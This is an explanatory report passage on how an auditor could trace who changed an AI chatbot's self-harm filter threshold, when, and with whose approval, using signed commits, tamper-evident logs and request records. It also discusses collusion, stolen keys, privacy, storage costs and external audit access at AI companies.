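| Find the settings | Request record: score 0.82, threshold 0.90, bundle b3f6... | Which settings the service recorded for this message | The company's filter software, or the chip's maker if the server supports attestation |
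| Find the source | Build provenance for b3f6... | The platform packed the bundle from commit c47a... at 09:46 | The build platform, unless the auditor repacks the files and gets the same hash |
| Find the author | Commit c47a... and its parent | Someone with A's key changed 0.70 to 0.90 | Whoever matched the key to A |
| Find the approver | Signed approval of files 5d1f... | Someone with B's key agreed to these exact files and to the rollout plan | Whoever matched the key to B |
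| Check the log | Inclusion proof for entry 6, and timestamps on the log's roots | The company logged the approval between 09:45 and 09:50 and hasn't altered it since | The timestamp authority and enough of the witnesses |

The auditor also has to check that the hash of the files in B's approval matches the one in A's commit, and that the commit and bundle match any identifiers in entry 6. The approval allowed a 10% trial from 10:00. The request record shows this user in the trial group at 11:04, so the company was using the new threshold as B had approved.

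The request record is the weakest evidence because the company's own software wrote it. The auditor can test it by running the same version of the classifier on the user's saved message. If the score is 0.82 again, a working filter with a threshold of 0.70 would have blocked the message.

The change happened in stages, each with its own time. A's computer dated the commit 09:12. If B's approval contains the log root published at 09:35, B signed it between 09:35 and 09:50. The new value went live at 10:00 and affected this user at 11:04. A lawyer would probably care most about the last two times, which depend on the company's request records, not the log.

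### A thief uses A's key

Now suppose that a thief used A's password and signing key to make the change, and that B approved it because it seemed to come from A. All five steps would give the same results, so the auditor would get the right time and approver but the wrong author.

Login records might reveal the mistake. If someone logged in from an unfamiliar computer while A was on a plane, the auditor can rule A out, but is left with only a network address. If the thief took control of A's laptop, even the login records will look normal. A could also make the change and, when someone complains, falsely claim that the key was stolen. The signature doesn't show which of these happened, so the auditor should write "someone using A's key" unless there is other evidence.

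The company could reduce the doubt by sending A a text message whenever A's key signs a change to a safeguard. If A received the message at 09:12 and didn't object until November, it would be much harder to believe that a thief had used the key.

### A and B work together

In another version, A writes the change and B approves it, though both know that the new threshold will let harmful replies through. They want the filter to cause fewer complaints before their bonuses are due. The auditor can correctly establish who made the change, when, and who approved it, but the reason recorded in the approval is false and the second signature added no protection.

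To test A's explanation for the change, the auditor can read a sample of the messages the filter blocked in the week before it. If hardly any came from people asking for help, the explanation was wrong, though A may have believed it. The auditor can also check whether A and B usually approve each other's work. Proof of a plan between them would have to come from interviews or private messages.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of outside audit for AI companies. At the second highest level, auditors would have access to internal communications about safety, but the paper warns that they still couldn't detect extremely sophisticated deception by several people working together.

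Random selection of reviewers would make collusion harder. If the platform picks each reviewer from ten engineers, A gets B only one time in ten. A could keep withdrawing the request until the platform picked B, but that would take ten attempts on average. The log should therefore include withdrawn requests.

### The company withholds the entry

Finally, suppose the company never logged the change, so the log it gives the auditor shows the threshold at 0.70 all month. Every proof still passes, because nobody altered the log.

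The auditor still has the user's chat. The company could forge a request record with a score of 0.66, which would explain why the message passed. But if the auditor can run the classifier and gets 0.82, that record is false. If the chat is genuine, the auditor can then report that either the log is wrong or the filter wasn't working.

The auditor still can't name A or B, or tell whether someone raised the threshold or switched the filter to log-only mode. Other users' saved chats could help date the change, but the trial would distort the result. During the trial, from 10:00 to 16:00, the service still blocked 90% of messages that scored between 0.70 and 0.90. If users sent one such message every ten minutes, the first to get through would arrive, on average, about 100 minutes after the trial began. An auditor who dated the change by that message would probably put it too late.

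### Who could answer each question?

The table assumes that the company kept full records and that nobody stole a key.

| Question | Developer | Auditor with internal access | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changed it? | A's account and key, and A's own explanation | The same, if the company supplies its login records and a list of whose key is whose | Nothing, unless the company names someone |
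| When? | To the second | Within five minutes for the log entry; to the second for live use, if the request records are honest | A rough period, from saved chats or repeated tests |
| With whose approval? | B's, and any discussion that led to it | B's, with the approval rule in force and B's answers in an interview | At most, a general description of the process |

Grok's users were in the last column in May 2025, when xAI gave them a time but no names.

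A company's internal auditors belong somewhere between the first two columns. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), under professional standards they should have unrestricted access to the records, systems and people they need. Below a minimum level of access, they can offer only limited assurance. The paper warns that under some restrictions they could judge what a policy is meant to do but not whether it works. An internal auditor who saw the two-person rule but not B's approval would be in that position.

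### One log for changes and approvals

The evidence in the threshold example comes from at least four systems, and few companies link their systems this neatly. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a bank whose records are scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. The paper proposes a single tamper-evident log in which an organisation could look up what changed, when, and who authorised it.

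Software would write some of the entries. One type, ServingConfigChanged, covers settings such as prompt templates and feature flags, and another, RolloutChanged, covers changes to a rollout. People would write the rest:

- an Approval, for example of a wider rollout
- a RiskWaiver, which allows a departure from the normal controls for a limited time or purpose
- an Attestation, such as a statement that testing is complete.

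Each decision has an owner, a reason, a scope and any conditions. Entries about the same service share an identifier, so an auditor can pull them out and read them in order. An industry could add its own rules, such as requiring an Approval before any deployment is complete.

A's change would fit this design well. The log would contain B's approval, the new setting, the rollout steps at 10:00 and 16:00, and Wednesday's return to 0.70. The researchers don't list filter thresholds among the settings to record, but each entry has a free-form field that could hold both numbers. They also suggest that a supplier could publish a signed pointer to an entry in its private log, with a few harmless details such as a version number. That would help a company that rents its classifier find out when the supplier updated it.

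To show that the idea is practical, Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small Python library that plugs into common tools for training and serving models. It adds each event to a hash-chained file and includes a checker that reports where the chain first breaks. They explain how such a log would help in two invented cases, a chatbot that recommends an unsuitable mortgage and an assistant that drafts doctors' notes. Nobody has used the log in a real investigation, and the researchers leave to future work how auditors would use it and whether it changes anyone's behaviour. They describe the effort of adding it as modest but give no measurements.

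The library's log would be weak evidence in a dispute. The library records a changed setting only if an engineer's script calls it, so an edit in a web console would leave no entry. Whoever runs the approval command types in the owner's name, and the library doesn't sign its entries, so one person could enter an approval in another's name. The researchers also state that replaying the chain shows whether anyone has removed entries from the end, but a hash chain can't show that by itself. Their full design allows for signatures and outside timestamps, and a company that wanted to convince an auditor would need both.

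### Did the change make users less safe?

Even a perfect record of the threshold change might not show whether it was a bad idea. Ojewale and colleagues accept this limit, acknowledging that their log can establish the order of events but not that one caused another.

An auditor can tell from the records that the old threshold would have blocked a particular message, but not whether the reply hurt the user or whether a preset refusal would have been any better for someone in distress.

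The auditor can also use Monday's trial to study the wider effect, by reading the replies to messages in the trial group that scored between 0.70 and 0.90. The auditor might find that 300 people got the help they had asked for and 20 got something harmful. The auditor would still have to decide whether that trade-off was acceptable, but couldn't count these cases without a record of each user's group.

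### Employees' and users' privacy

The records have to identify employees to show who changed a safeguard and who approved it. They also reveal when people log in, how fast they approve changes and how often a colleague reverses their work, and a manager could easily use this to rank staff. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs shouldn't become an excuse for watching workers or users. They want companies to limit who can read the logs and to record each time someone does.

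The company could replace names in the log with key numbers. The personnel department would keep the list of who holds each key and show the auditor the relevant names after an incident. In a team of five, colleagues would probably guess who had made a change, but outsiders with a copy of the log wouldn't.

Users have more to lose, because a request record with a high self-harm score is sensitive even without the message if anyone can connect it to a person. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging hashes and redacted summaries, with stricter controls on the full text. The hash of a short message, like that of a threshold, needs to include a random value. An auditor who has that value can find the right record using only the complainant's saved message, without reading anyone else's.

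### The cost of keeping the records

Records of a few setting changes a day take up almost no space, but request records take up more. At 500 bytes each, ten million request records a day come to about 1.8 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. A service with a billion requests a day would need 100 times as much, not counting backups.

The company could delete individual records after a set period and keep only hourly totals for each server and settings bundle. This would save money and protect users' privacy, but make late complaints harder to investigate. The totals would show that both thresholds were in use at 11:00 on Monday, but not which one this user had. In the mortgage example, the customer's complaint reaches the bank months after the chatbot went live, so a 30-day limit would be too short. A year seems more reasonable for safety filters, though any limit will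 exclude some complaints.

Auditors' time costs far more than storage. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives rough estimates for its four levels of assurance, and the last column applies them to the threshold change.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Usually a few weeks; $300,000 to $600,000 | Very little, because the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements |
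| Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Whether A and B followed the approval process, if the change is in the sample |
| High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most attempts to conceal a change, through continuous monitoring |
| Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, with the help of tamper-evident logs and hardware checks |

These prices cover a company's safety and security in general, so tracing a single threshold should cost much less. The proposal includes tamper-evident logging only at the highest level, and gives late 2027 as the date when that level might be ready. That seems unnecessarily late for safety settings, because the proposal covers the company's whole infrastructure, whereas a witnessed log of a few text entries a day uses existing software. A company could give such a log to an auditor who was there for only three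 weeks.

### Access depends on the developer

An auditor can trace the harmful reply to B's approval only if the company hands over the records. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They mainly tested models and seldom examined the controls around them. Companies also often updated their systems without arranging a new assessment. According to the paper, relaxing a filter threshold, even for some users or at certain times of day, can make an audit's conclusions out of date.

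Access has since improved in at least one case. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR had only the company's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

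The public may still have to take a lot on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that evidence had been redacted, and disagree with the company in public. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

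METR was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so its work isn't evidence about the quality of Anthropic's configuration records. But similar terms would suit an audit of the threshold change. The auditor could report that two authorised people had approved the change before it went live, without publishing their names or the threshold itself. The right to disclose redactions is particularly valuable. An auditor should also be able to disclose that a company refused to hand over a record, because otherwise the public can't tell a clean result from an incomplete one.

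A law can make an audit compulsory, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for the largest online platforms. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined the first published reports, about 180 pages in total, which the accounting firms EY and KPMG wrote on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The YouTube report is a "Non-Confidential Version", so the public may not see everything even when the law requires an audit.

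In the US, six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Under the accord they signed in September, the auditor will assess whether internal safety controls work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Mascellino's summary doesn't mention configuration records, although an auditor could hardly test a filter properly without asking who can change it. The pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).
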